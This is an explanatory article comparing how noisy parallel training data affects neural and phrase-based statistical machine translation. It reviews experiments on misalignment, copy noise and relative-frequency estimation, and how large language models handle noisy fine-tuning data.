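# Why noisy training data harms neural sequence models more than older statistical ones

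## Statistical and neural sequence models, and what counts as noise

A sequence model assigns probabilities to strings of words or other symbols. Researchers have compared the older and newer kinds most closely on machine translation. From the early 2000s until the mid-2010s, the leading translation systems were statistical. They counted how often short phrases in one language matched short phrases in another, and built new sentences from those phrases. Neural networks then replaced them. Both kinds learn from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations, and these corpora contain mistakes, sometimes many. When researchers trained both kinds on the same flawed corpora, the neural systems usually lost more quality. The common explanation is that a statistical system's counts favour correct translations because these outnumber the scattered errors, whereas a neural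 network memorises individual errors.

### Phrase-based translation

*Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) describes a simple form of the statistical approach. Training starts with word alignment, in which a separate program uses regularities across the whole corpus to work out which words in each sentence pair translate each other. The next step collects every pair of phrases whose words are aligned only with each other. From *es gibt ein Problem* and *there is a problem*, it would collect *ein* with *a*, *ein Problem* with *a problem*, and *es gibt* with *there is*. A word-by-word dictionary would miss the last pair, because *es gibt* literally means "it gives".

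These pairs go into a phrase table, where the probability of a translation is the fraction of the phrase's occurrences that were paired with it. The phrases are short, and Koehn and colleagues found that limiting them to three words already gave top performance. But the tables are large, with 320,000 sentence pairs yielding about 3.2 million distinct phrase pairs of up to four words, many of which occurred only once.

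A language model, which estimates how likely a word is after the few words before it, steers the system towards fluent output. Other components govern reordering and length. Och and Ney (2004), in *The Alignment Template Approach to Statistical Machine Translation*, described the log-linear combination that became usual for putting such parts together:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_m \lambda_m h_m(x, y)$$

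Here $x$ is the source sentence, $y$ a candidate translation, each $h_m$ a score such as the logarithm of a phrase or language-model probability, and each $\lambda_m$ the weight of that score. There are few weights because there are few scores. The system in *The Impact of Sentence Alignment Errors on Phrase-Based Machine Translation Performance* (Goutte, Carpuat and Foster, 2012) had twelve scores: one from the language model, four from translation probabilities, six for reordering and one for the word count. A tuning program chooses the weights using a separate set of sentences. Nearly everything else the system has learned is stored in tables of counts, so a bad sentence pair mostly affects the entries for the phrases it contains.

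### Neural translation

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, replaced this assembly of parts with one network. Its encoder turns each source token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token and its surroundings. (A token is a word or a fragment of one; many systems split rare words into pieces.) Its decoder then produces the translation one token at a time. At each step a mechanism called attention takes a weighted average of the source vectors, with fresh weights for each target token, and the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole translation is the product of these steps:

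$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

A neural model bases each prediction on the entire source sentence and all of the output so far, whereas a phrase-based system uses only a phrase of a few words and a short stretch of preceding output. Koehn and Knowles (2017) stress this difference in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability that the network gives to the training targets. For one sentence pair, *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) gives it as a sum over target tokens:

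$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

A target token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss (in natural logarithms), and one with probability 0.001 adds about 6.9, whether or not the target is a good translation. If anything, a wrong target adds more to the loss as the network improves, because a better network assigns it a lower probability. During training, the decoder receives the preceding tokens from the corpus, but in use it has to build on its own output, including any mistakes.

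Training makes many small adjustments to the network's parameters, and all sentence pairs affect the same parameters. The network has no separate entry for *es gibt* that unrelated pairs would leave unchanged. Training also goes over the corpus repeatedly. In the experiments reported in *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Parallel Corpus Filtering* (Koehn, Khayrallah and colleagues, 2018), neural systems made up to 20 passes, or epochs, over corpora of 10 million words and up to 10 over corpora of 100 million. Building a phrase table requires counting the extracted phrases only once, although the word aligner that runs beforehand does iterate.

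The early networks were mostly recurrent, meaning they carried a running state from one token to the next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which drops recurrence and uses attention alone. It still predicts token by token with a cross-entropy loss. Large language models do the same in their main phase of training, but they continue a text instead of translating a source sentence.

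### Finding a translation and scoring it

Neither kind of system can score every possible output, so both use beam search. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) describes the neural version. The decoder holds a small number $k$ of partial translations, extends each with every word in the vocabulary, and keeps only the $k$ most likely results. A translation is complete when the decoder adds an end-of-sentence marker. The phrase-based decoder of 2003 worked similarly but added whole phrases instead of single words. A beam of 100 was enough, and wider beams changed only a few translations.

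Neural systems use narrower beams, 5 in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* and 12 in the 2018 filtering task, and they respond differently to wider ones. Koehn and Knowles found that quality fell once the beam grew past a narrow range. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) still lists this "beam search curse" among the method's known limitations. A wider beam searches more thoroughly for the sentence the network rates as most likely, so if the result gets worse, the network must be giving some bad sentences higher probability than good ones.

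Quality here nearly always means BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a system's output and human reference translations. It measures what share of the output's single words and runs of two, three and four words also occur in the reference, and it penalises output that is too short. Bahdanau and colleagues reported 28.5 for their best network on an English-French test and 33.3 for Moses, the standard phrase-based software. On sentences without unknown words, the network scored slightly higher, 36.2 to 35.6. Three years later, the Transformer of Vaswani and colleagues reached 41.8 on the English-French task from the same 2014 competition. Scores on different test sets or language pairs are not comparable, and BLEU reflects meaning only through shared words.

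### Noise in training and noise in the input

Training noise means wrong, corrupted or mismatched examples in the data a model learns from. The literature also uses "noise" for errors in the text given to a trained model, which is a separate problem.

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) studied errors of the latter sort by giving models trained on clean text damaged sentences to translate. Swapping two letters inside each German word of four letters or more cut one system's BLEU score from 34.2 to 3.4. Replacing words with real misspellings, wherever one was recorded, cut it to 10.7. If anything, the training data were too clean. Training another of the models on misspelled German paired with correct English raised its score on naturally misspelled text from 9.4 to 26.3. Noise in the source text can therefore be useful as long as the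 target text is correct.

In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) found that recent multilingual models and large language models are far more robust to many kinds of bad input than earlier models, even though none of the open language models they tested used a technique designed to improve robustness. This finding doesn't show how wrong targets affect a model during training.

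Wrong targets are common in text from the web. In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) sorted 200 German-English sentence pairs from a raw web crawl by hand and judged 23% acceptable. Another 41% were misaligned, meaning that the two sentences were not translations of each other. In 20% both sides were in the same language, and in 4% the target was identical to the source. Other corpora are cleaner, to varying degrees. From samples of 300 pairs each, Goutte and colleagues estimated that 1.2% of the European Parliament's proceedings were misaligned, compared with 13.1% of a corpus of 22.5 million pairs, which amounts to almost 3 million misaligned pairs.

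### Wrong, rare, random and systematic

An outlier, a training example unlike most others, may be a wrong translation or a good but rare one, and a method that measures only how unusual a pair is will confuse the two. For example, a corpus might pair *Die Sitzung beginnt um neun Uhr* ("The meeting begins at nine o'clock") with *The meeting ends at nine o'clock*, where only the verb is wrong. It might also pair *Da liegt der Hund begraben* (literally "That is where the dog lies buried") with *That is the crux of the matter*, which is an excellent translation even though none of the content words correspond.

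The distinction matters because learning from rare examples is often desirable. Koehn and Knowles compared a neural and a phrase-based system with equal overall BLEU scores. The neural system correctly translated 52.2% of words that occurred just once in training, compared with 48.6% for the phrase-based system.

It is also not always clear whether a sentence pair is wrong. In *Detecting Cross-Lingual Semantic Divergence for Neural Machine Translation*, Carpuat, Vyas and Niu (2017) asked a bilingual speaker to check 100 random pairs of film subtitles, and 37 of them differed in meaning, mostly because of liberties that subtitlers ordinarily take. The researchers distinguished such differences from plain noise. A pair whose two sides are identical can also be legitimate, as in a list of country names that both languages spell the same way.

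The most important distinction among plainly wrong examples is between random and systematic noise. Random noise has no pattern. If *Der Zug fährt um acht Uhr ab* ("The train leaves at eight o'clock") is paired with *Our office is closed on Sundays*, nothing in the German predicts the English, and the next misaligned pair will be wrong in some unrelated way. A network can predict that target well only by storing something specific to the pair. If the German sentence is instead paired with an untranslated copy of itself, the error is systematic because it follows a rule. This is called copy noise, and a network that has learned to copy can predict every other pair of this kind, including ones it has never seen.

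Khayrallah and Koehn created both types of noise artificially. They shuffled one side of a clean corpus to imitate misalignment, and put the same sentence on both sides to imitate missing translation. They also added text in a third language, very short segments, and sentences with their words in random order. Scrambled sentences are harder to classify as one type or the other, because each order is arbitrary but a model might still learn to produce disordered text.

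### The usual explanation in four premises

With these terms in hand, the usual explanation comes apart into four claims:

1. The same training noise harms neural models more than phrase-based ones.
2. Relative-frequency estimates dilute errors, so that each scattered wrong translation receives too little probability to displace the right one.
3. Neural networks memorise outliers: they come to predict particular atypical examples because they trained on them.
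4. This memorising causes the additional harm.

The premises come from different papers. Goutte and colleagues offered the second in 2012 to explain why phrase-based systems tolerated so much misalignment. Carpuat and colleagues proposed the third and fourth together in 2017, writing cautiously that neural models "might attempt to memorize" the peculiarities of divergent pairs and that this "might hurt generalization". Their evidence came from image classification, where an experiment had shown that models could fit randomly assigned labels. The broadest early evidence for the first premise came from Khayrallah and Koehn, who found in 2018 that most, though not all, of their noise types harmed the neural system more than the statistical one.

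The fourth premise is the most open to doubt, because it could be false even if the other three are true. A network might store a misaligned pair about trains and office hours but never reproduce it, because no later sentence triggers it. The damage might instead come from systematic errors, which the network has learned as general behavior.

Most of the evidence comes from machine translation because researchers there trained both kinds of model on the same data. Khayrallah and Koehn gave a phrase-based and a neural system the same clean corpus and the same noisy additions. The 2018 filtering task made a similar comparison on a larger scale, using subsets that 17 teams had selected from a billion-word web crawl. The comparisons are imperfect because both studies withheld the large amounts of extra target-language text that phrase-based systems normally use for their language models, which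 probably lowered the statistical systems' scores. Research on large language models can test whether networks memorise outliers and what follows when they do, but it provides little evidence about the gap between neural and statistical models because most of it includes no statistical system for comparison.

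## The measured gap between neural and phrase-based translation

The premise that the same training noise harms neural models more than phrase-based ones goes back mainly to a 2018 experiment by Khayrallah and Koehn. They trained a neural and a phrase-based system on clean German-English text, then trained both again after adding an equal amount of raw web crawl. The neural system fell from 27.2 BLEU to 17.3, while the phrase-based one rose from 24.0 to 25.2. Later work has tended to build on this result without repeating the experiment. In *Detecting Various Types of Noise for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), for example, Herold, Rosendahl and colleagues adopted the 2018 ranking of noise types by harm and tested only how well filtering programs could detect each type.

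### The 2018 experiment

The clean corpus combined the European Parliament's proceedings, news commentary and EU press releases, about 83 million tokens in each language. The test set was news from 2017. The neural system was a shallow recurrent network with attention. Khayrallah and Koehn stopped training it when its cross-entropy loss on a separate set of clean sentences stopped improving, then combined the four saved versions with the best BLEU scores on that set. This gave the network some protection by excluding versions that noise had damaged more. The phrase-based system was Moses, with phrases of up to five words. Its language model was trained on the English side of whatever corpus the experiment used, including the noise.

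Each type of noise was added at several levels, from 5% to 100% of the size of the clean corpus. Much of the noise came from the clean corpus. With shuffled pairs at the 100% level, every German sentence occurred twice, once with its own translation and once with a random English sentence. The untranslated pairs had either English on both sides, which makes only the source side wrong, or German on both sides, which is copy noise. The French text came from a collection of EU publications, and the short segments came from sources such as film subtitles, software messages and descriptions of medicines.

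The raw crawl came from ParaCrawl, a project that gathers translated web pages. In an audit of 200 pairs from this crawl, only 23% counted as acceptable, even under a lenient standard that allowed pairs made up mostly of names and numbers, such as the date line above a web comment.

The table gives the change in BLEU from the clean baselines of 27.2 for the neural system and 24.0 for the phrase-based one.

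| Noise added | Neural, 20% added | Phrase-based, 20% added | Neural, 100% added | Phrase-based, 100% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned sentences | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| Source words in random order | −0.8 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| Target words in random order | −0.8 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| French in place of the German source | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| French in place of the English target | −0.5 | −0.2 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
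| English on both sides | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| German on both sides (copy noise) | −21.6 | −0.2 | −24.0 | −2.9 |
| Segments of at most 2 words | −0.5 | −0.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Segments of at most 5 words | +0.8 | +0.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Raw web crawl | −2.5 | +0.4 | −9.9 | +1.2 |

In most rows of the table, noise hurt the neural system more than the phrase-based one, but usually by a small margin. Misaligned pairs, the most common fault in the crawl, lowered the neural system's score by at most 1.9 BLEU and the phrase-based system's by at most 0.6. The phrase-based system presumably lost less because scattered wrong phrases rarely outnumber the right ones in a phrase table. Even with as many misaligned pairs as correct ones, the neural system scored 25.3, higher than the phrase-based system's score on clean data. Scrambled target sentences ended up hurting both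 systems equally. Pairs with English on both sides hurt the phrase-based system slightly more, and segments of up to five words helped both systems at the 20% level.

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. Scrambled source sentences lowered the neural system's score by 0.8 BLEU at the 20% level but by only 0.6 at 50%. More noise of the same kind should not help, so the scores probably vary by a few tenths between training runs, and the paper does not report that variation.

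Copy noise hurt the neural system far more than other noise did. At the 5% level, where about one training pair in 21 was a copy, the neural score dropped from 27.2 to 17.6. It was 11.2 at 10% and 3.2 at both 50% and 100%. The phrase-based system still scored 21.1 at the 100% level, where there were as many copies as clean pairs.

These separate tests allow a rough guess at which noise in the raw crawl did the damage. Misaligned pairs made up 41% of the audited sample, yet adding pure misalignment at half the size of the clean corpus lowered the neural system's score by only 1.1 BLEU. Pairs with identical sides made up only 4% of the sample, but 5% copy noise lowered the score by 9.6. Copies may therefore account for most of the 9.9 points lost with the crawl. This estimate is uncertain because 4% of the 200-pair sample is only eight pairs, and some of those may have had English on both sides,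 which did little harm. If it is roughly right, the headline result is mainly evidence about copying. The phrase-based system's gain probably has a simpler explanation: the crawl added some good translations and fresh English text for the language model, while shuffled sentences from the clean corpus added neither.

### Copied and French output

Khayrallah and Koehn checked the output for copying. With copy noise at 20%, 60% of the neural system's output sentences were identical to the German source, and many others were partial copies. With copy noise at 10%, 57% of the output sentences were fewer edits away from the source than from the reference translation. The phrase-based systems returned at most one exact copy in the test set of 3,004 sentences.

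The researchers also tracked the neural system's BLEU score on the development sentences during training. With copy noise in the corpus, the score first rose and then fell, which they took as a sign that the network was overfitting to the copied part of the corpus. However, a network that copies new sentences has done more than memorize individual training examples. They also pointed out that the BLEU scores came from beam search, whereas the training loss is calculated with the correct preceding words. Translations can therefore get worse while the loss keeps improving. The reason copies in particular do so much harm lies in how beam search works.

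French targets also follow a rule that a network could learn, but the neural system rarely produced French. At the 100% level, where half of the target text in training was French, 6.7% of its output sentences were French. At lower levels the share ranged from 0.2% to 3.3%. Nearly all of these sentences were entirely French, so the network mostly used one language per sentence. The phrase-based system produced only one sentence that was mostly French.

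Khayrallah and Koehn attributed the low figure to a difference in domain, meaning the kind of source a text comes from, with its own topics and style. The French pairs came from EU publications, while the test sentences were news and resembled the clean corpus more closely. They reasoned that the network had learned to write French for sentences like those in the EU publications and English for sentences like those in the clean corpus. They did not test this by adding French targets from a matching domain. The copy noise did match because they had made it from the clean corpus, so the network would have had no way to determine from a German test sentence whether to translate or copy it.

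### What the design leaves open

The experiment covered one language pair in one direction. It tested only one neural architecture, a shallow recurrent network, although the Transformer was already available.

The noise was also added to the clean corpus without replacing any of it, so "100%" means that noise made up half of the mixture. This design helps answer whether to add doubtful data to a good corpus. It gives less guidance for languages where a web crawl is nearly all the available data, because a system trained on such a corpus has no large set of clean pairs to learn from.

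The lack of extra English text also affects the comparison, though it is hard to judge by how much. When Koehn and Knowles gave a phrase-based English-Spanish system a large additional language model, its score rose from 28.4 to 30.4. In the 2018 comparison, a similar model trained on clean English might also have made the phrase-based system produce less German and French output. If so, the measured gap for those types of noise is too small.

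### Small corpora and unfamiliar text

Neural systems of that period also had weaknesses that could be mistaken for sensitivity to noise but appeared even when the training translations were correct, such as their need for large amounts of data. Koehn and Knowles trained English-Spanish systems on fractions of a corpus of 385.7 million words. With 1/1024 of the corpus, about 0.4 million words, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the phrase-based system 16.4. The neural system led 25.7 to 24.7 with 1/16 of the corpus, or 24.1 million words, and 31.1 to 28.4 with all of it.

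Lack of data can't explain the 2018 result, because the clean corpus was well above the size at which neural systems began to outperform phrase-based ones, and adding noise did not remove any clean data. But when researchers replace clean pairs with noisy ones, or train on small selections from a noisy crawl, as in the filtering competitions that followed, a neural system may do badly partly because it has too few good examples.

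Domain is a more serious confound. Koehn and Knowles trained neural and phrase-based German-English systems on each of five domains and tested every system on all five. The two kinds of system performed similarly on the domain they were trained on, but the neural systems did worse on nearly all of the others. When trained on medical text and tested on legal text, the neural system scored 3.9 and the phrase-based system scored 10.2. Neural mistranslations could also be fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, the neural system trained on software text translated *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you") as "Switches to paused".

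They also trained systems on all five domains together, and one result looks much like the raw-crawl result. Software text supplied only about 2% of the combined words. Compared with training on software text alone, training on all five domains lowered the neural score on software text from 42.1 to 35.3 and raised the phrase-based score from 39.8 to 44.7. Nobody had corrupted the added text, but it was not entirely clean, since 72% of the combined words came from film subtitles, which are often loose translations. The added text did not hurt the neural system in every domain, and its score on medical text rose from 39.4 to 45.1.

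Part of the damage from the raw crawl may therefore come from unfamiliar kinds of text rather than errors. This cannot explain the modest gap that remains for the misaligned pairs, which contained exactly the same sentences as the clean corpus.

Large language models have weakened one of these confounds. *Salute the Classic* (2024) revisits the same problems with Llama-2, an open language model from Meta trained on large amounts of text before any training on translation. The version with 7 billion parameters reached its best German-English score with just 100,000 sentence pairs. The version with 13 billion did best with 10,000 pairs, at 43.6 BLEU, and fell to 40.0 with 10 million. This decline complicates tests of noise, because adding pairs can itself lower such a model's score. The domain problem also remained, as a model fine-tuned on translations of the Koran could score as much as 40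 points lower on legal text than one fine-tuned on law.

### Counts and networks on scanned text

Direct comparisons outside translation are scarce. Todorov and Colavizza (2022), in *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models*, compared several models on text with errors from optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of scanned pages into text. They trained each model from scratch twice, once on the raw OCR output and once on a corrected version of the same documents.

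One of the models was purely count-based. It scored each pair of words by how much more often they occurred near each other than chance would predict:

$$\text{PPMI}(w,c) = \max\left(\log_2 \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)},\ 0\right)$$

Here $P(w,c)$ is the probability of finding word $w$ together with word $c$, and $P(w)$ and $P(c)$ are their separate probabilities. The other models included Word2Vec, a small neural network that learns to predict a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word; GloVe, which fits vectors to a table of co-occurrence counts; and two Transformers, BERT and ALBERT. For every word, Todorov and Colavizza compared the lists of most similar words from the two versions of each model. A large overlap meant the OCR errors had changed the model little.

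In Dutch, English and French, the count-based model and Word2Vec mostly kept more of their neighbours than the Transformers did, but in German the Transformers did best. The German corpus was the largest of the four, at almost 16 million characters, and had by far the worst OCR, with about 81% of words wrong.

The models that held up do not divide into counting and neural ones, although the results in three of the four languages seem at first to support the premise. Word2Vec is a neural network and held up well, while GloVe works from counts and did not. The preparation of the text also favoured the simpler models. Todorov and Colavizza removed every word that occurred fewer than five times before training them, which would have discarded many one-off misreadings, but left such words in for BERT and ALBERT. Counting the same text twice also gives the same result, whereas a neural network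 starts from random values, so its word neighbours would differ somewhat between two runs on identical clean text. Finally, the overlap measures only how far a model moved from the version trained on clean text, and a model could move a long way and still be the better one for a practical task.

### Transformers and language models

We found no study that repeats the 2018 comparison by training a phrase-based system and either a Transformer or a translator based on a large language model on the same corpus, with one type of noise added at a time. The remaining evidence comes from experiments on neural models alone, which can't measure the gap but give some indication of whether the 2018 result for neural models still holds.

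In the closest match, *How to Learn in a Noisy World?*, Meng, Wu and Monz (2024) trained a large Transformer on German-English text, replacing 10%, 30% or 50% of 5.8 million clean pairs with raw ParaCrawl data. With half of the corpus replaced, the model scored 29.6 BLEU. Training on the clean half alone gave 32.0, so adding the crawl data lowered the score by 2.4 points. In 2018, a mixture with the same proportions and a clean part of similar size lowered the recurrent network's score by 9.9 points. The newer architecture may explain some of the difference, but the crawl samples and clean corpora also differed, and a sample with fewer copies would have done less harm.

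Meng and colleagues also questioned whether random shuffling imitates misalignment well. They had people rate how much meaning the two sides of a pair shared, on a scale from 1 to 5. Real misaligned pairs from the web averaged 3.1 and shuffled ones 1.2. They therefore made more realistic errors by using one of two automatic scoring programs to pick a wrong target with a similar meaning for each source sentence. When such pairs filled half of the German-English corpus, they lowered BLEU by 1.5 or 2.0 compared with the clean half alone, depending on the program. Shuffled pairs had lowered the 2018 network's score by about as much. On English-Sinhala, with only 0.9 million pairs and a smaller Transformer, the drop was 2.8 or 6.6, so the harm from misalignment may depend heavily on how much good data there is.

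A larger corpus does not necessarily cure the problem. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained Transformers on English-German corpora of up to 512 million pairs. They corrupted one side of the corpus at a time, replacing 10% of characters, deleting 15% of words and mismatching 10% of sentences. The loss on held-out text followed a simple curve:

$$L(D) = \alpha \left(\frac{1}{D} + C\right)^{p}$$

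$D$ is the number of sentence pairs in millions, and $\alpha$, $C$ and $p$ are constants fitted to the results. The exponent $p$, which governs how fast the loss falls as data grow, was about 0.3 with or without noise. The fitted value of $\alpha C^p$, the level at which the loss stops falling, was about 0.87 for the clean corpus, 1.00 with noise in the source and 1.98 with noise in the target. For a network of this size, more data of the same quality would not have closed the gap between the clean corpus and the one with target noise. A higher loss does not necessarily mean worse translations, because a network that has learned that some targets are corrupt will give the right words less probability but may still rank them first.

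Random errors seem to do little harm to language models already trained on large amounts of text. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) replaced up to 40% of the reference translations in an English-French corpus with unrelated sentences. At the 40% level, Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters, fell from 51.95 BLEU to 50.37, and Qwen2, with 0.5 billion, fell from 44.80 to 42.68. GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, fell from 5.08 to 1.84, but it could barely translate even without the added noise. The comparison is uneven because fine-tuning changed all of GPT-2's parameters but only small components added to the other two models.

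The harm from noise can also depend on how a user prompts the model. In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter language model mainly on English text, and then on parallel data with or without automatic filtering. Filtering raised its English-Chinese score from 9.62 to 24.20 when the prompt contained no example translations. With five examples in the prompt, the model trained on unfiltered data scored 32.61 and the one trained on filtered data scored 32.28. The first model could evidently translate, but needed examples to do so reliably. Filtering changed the scores little in the other three translation directions. The researchers trained each model only once.

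Systematic errors in the target are more harmful, even for these models. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, fine-tuned Llama-2 on either 32 or 1,024 sentence pairs, some of them with one side translated by machine. Flaws in the target did much more damage than flaws in the source. The most damage came from German targets that a program had translated word by word from English, which made the model translate largely literally in other directions too. After fine-tuning on 1,024 such pairs, it translated a German sentence meaning "I find that honestly very annoying" as "The find I honestly said very annoying", although it had never been fine-tuned to translate into English.

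## How relative-frequency estimates dilute errors

Shuffled sentence pairs did little harm to the phrase-based system in the 2018 experiment. The usual explanation is that the system relies on counts, and correct translations outnumber scattered errors. This explanation works for phrases that occur often and errors that don't repeat. It fails for phrases that occur only once, which make up much of a typical phrase table, and for errors that follow a pattern.

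### The estimate

For a source phrase $s$ and a target phrase $t$, the relative-frequency estimate is

$$P(t \mid s) = \frac{\text{count}(s,t)}{\text{count}(s)}$$

Here $\text{count}(s,t)$ is the number of times the extraction step paired $s$ with $t$, and $\text{count}(s)$ is the number of times it paired $s$ with anything. Koehn and colleagues used this estimate without smoothing. Many systems also use the reverse probability, $P(s \mid t)$, which they estimate the same way.

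No other table gives the extracted phrase pairs a higher probability. To see why, let every $P(t \mid s)$ vary freely, except that the probabilities for each source phrase must add up to 1. The log-likelihood of the extracted pairs is

$$\sum_{s,t} \text{count}(s,t)\,\log P(t \mid s)$$

Maximising this under the constraint, with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_s$ for each source phrase, gives $\text{count}(s,t)/P(t \mid s) = \lambda_s$. The probabilities are therefore proportional to the counts, and because they add up to 1, $\lambda_s$ equals $\text{count}(s)$.

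This log-likelihood, negated and divided by the number of pairs, is a cross-entropy loss. A phrase table and a neural network are therefore fitted by the same criterion but differ in their parameters. The table has a separate probability for each phrase pair, and the probabilities for one source phrase do not constrain those for another. If a phrase has occurred 100 times, 80 of them with its usual translation, one more occurrence with a wrong translation lowers the usual translation's probability only from 80/100 to 80/101.

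Suppose the remaining 20 occurrences have a second correct translation. The table below shows how the counts change when errors replace some of the correct pairs.

| Translation | No errors | 30% random errors | 50% errors, all the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 80 | 56 | 40 |
| B (correct) | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| C (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Thirty other wrong phrases | 0 | 1 each | 0 |

Random errors take the same fraction from A and B, so A remains four times as probable as B and is now 56 times as probable as any wrong phrase. Even with 90% random errors, A would occur 8 times and each of the ninety wrong phrases only once. Real errors would overlap somewhat, because common English phrases occur in many sentences. If every error is the same phrase, C, then C becomes more probable than A once it makes up more than four ninths (about 44%) of the occurrences.

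Dilution also requires a phrase to occur repeatedly. A phrase might have one correct translation and a 30% chance of error at each occurrence, with every error different. If the phrase occurs ten times, the chance that the correct translation is not more frequent than every error is about 1 in 7,000. If it occurs three times, the chance is 22%, mostly from ties, and if it occurs once, it is 30%.

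### Misalignment in the Canadian Hansard

Goutte and colleagues tested how well phrase-based translation tolerates misaligned sentence pairs, using 8.2 million French-English pairs from Hansard, the record of the Canadian parliament. A hand check of 300 pairs put the original misalignment rate at about 0.5%. They raised it in steps of 10 percentage points, up to 90%, by selecting pairs at random and moving each English sentence to the next French sentence in the selection. Doing this six times at each level gave 54 corrupted corpora. This noise replaced correct pairs, unlike the noise in the 2018 experiment.

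The system scored 37.59 BLEU on the original corpus and an average of 37.31 with 30% misalignment. At 50% it lost less than one point, and at 70% it scored 36.13. Quality fell steeply only beyond that, and METEOR, another automatic score, showed much the same pattern. The size of the corpus helps explain these figures, since about 2.4 million correct pairs remained even at 70% misalignment. A small corpus with the same proportion of errors would leave many more phrases with too few correct occurrences to outweigh the wrong ones.

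Next, the researchers deleted exactly the pairs they had corrupted, which no real filter could do, and retrained the system. Until the noise level was very high, this perfect filtering gave slightly worse translations than leaving the errors in. They suspected that filtering hurt the language model by removing useful training text, since a misaligned English sentence is still good English.

To check, they built a hybrid whose language model learned from all the English sentences while its translation and reordering components learned only from the correct pairs. The hybrid beat the filtered system at every noise level, as they had suspected it would. It also provides the most direct test of dilution, because it differed from the system trained on noisy data only in keeping wrong pairs out of the phrase table and the reordering component. Both had the same language model and the same correct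 pairs. Their scores were very close up to about 30% misalignment, but the hybrid was clearly better above 40%, so diluted errors still do harm at high noise levels, even in a corpus this large.

Goutte and colleagues also inspected the phrase-table entries that the system used for its development and test sentences. As misalignment increased, the average number of translations per source phrase rose, and the average probability of the most likely one fell. They described the distribution as getting "broader" and "flatter". In the worked example, the number of translations likewise rises from two to 32, and the top probability drops from 0.80 to 0.56.

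Two other features of the system probably helped. It extracted only phrases with consistent word alignments, which may have excluded some of the nonsense from misaligned pairs. It also kept only the 30 most probable translations of each source phrase, so for very common phrases, most one-off errors never reached the decoder.

The researchers suggested that misalignment might even act as a regulariser, keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely, because input noise can do this. Their results offer little support for this, since the smoothed curve of BLEU scores fell with every increase in noise.

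### A translation memory as a control

The same study included a translation memory, a tool that helps human translators by looking up earlier translations of similar sentences. The version that Goutte and colleagues built did not pool its evidence. It searched the training corpus for the French sentence most similar to the one it had to translate and returned the English sentence paired with it.

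The translation memory scored only 13.64 BLEU on the original corpus, 9.75 with 30% misalignment, and 1.97 with 90%. These losses of 28% and 86% are close to the share of wrong pairs in the corpus, as expected when each output depends on a single training pair. The phrase-based system lost less than 1% of its score at 30% misalignment.

The phrase-based system is robust because it combines many examples in each estimate, not simply because it is an older, non-neural method. The translation memory isn't neural either, and it was very fragile. This supports the second premise and suggests that neural networks could also be fragile if they rely on single examples, but a nearest-neighbour lookup can't show whether they do.

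### Phrases that occur once

When a phrase occurs only once, no other occurrences can dilute an error. Its single recorded translation gets a probability of 1, whether or not the sentence pair it came from was correct. Foster, Kuhn and Johnson (2006), in *Phrasetable Smoothing for Statistical Machine Translation*, called this the most obvious example of overfitting in phrase tables. This phrase pair gets a higher probability than a well-attested one such as A in the example, which has 0.80. The difference matters because the decoder can divide a sentence into phrases in many ways, so a rare long phrase competes with the frequent short phrases that cover the same words.

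Such pairs are very common. When Koehn and colleagues doubled their corpus, the phrase table also roughly doubled, because so many phrases were new. Johnson, Martin and colleagues (2007), in *Improving Translation Quality by Discarding Most of the Phrasetable*, used three corpora of about 700,000 sentence pairs from the European Parliament. Their figures imply that between 46% and 54% of phrase-table entries paired a source phrase found in only one sentence with a target phrase also found in only one.

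A phrase-table entry that depends on a single sentence pair has a probability of 1 if that pair is in the corpus and doesn't exist otherwise. In this sense, count-based models memorise too. However, they can also use the shorter phrases inside a rare phrase, which have usually occurred many times. A neural network has no such table of shorter phrases.

Phrase-based models memorised much more when researchers trained them to maximise the likelihood of whole sentences. The relative-frequency formula maximises only the likelihood of the phrases already extracted, which include all the overlapping phrases in a sentence pair, short and long. Several groups tried to improve on this with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating how each sentence pair divides into phrases and updating the phrase probabilities to match. The results were generally worse than those from simple counting.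 DeNero, Bouchard-Côté and Klein (2008), in *Sampling Alignment Structure under a Bayesian Translation Model*, described the failure as one in which "overly large phrases memorize the training data".

Moore and Quirk (2007), in *An Iteratively-Trained Segmentation-Free Phrase Translation Model for Statistical Machine Translation*, explain the mechanism, drawing on an earlier analysis by DeNero and others. A rare source phrase has few competing translations, so the model can give nearly all of the probability to the one in that training sentence. Splitting the training sentences into the rarest possible phrases therefore raises the sentences' likelihood, although those phrases seldom occur in new text. DeNero and others found that the uncertainty about a phrase's translation was 1.55 bits in the trained model and 3.76 bits in the model estimated from counts.

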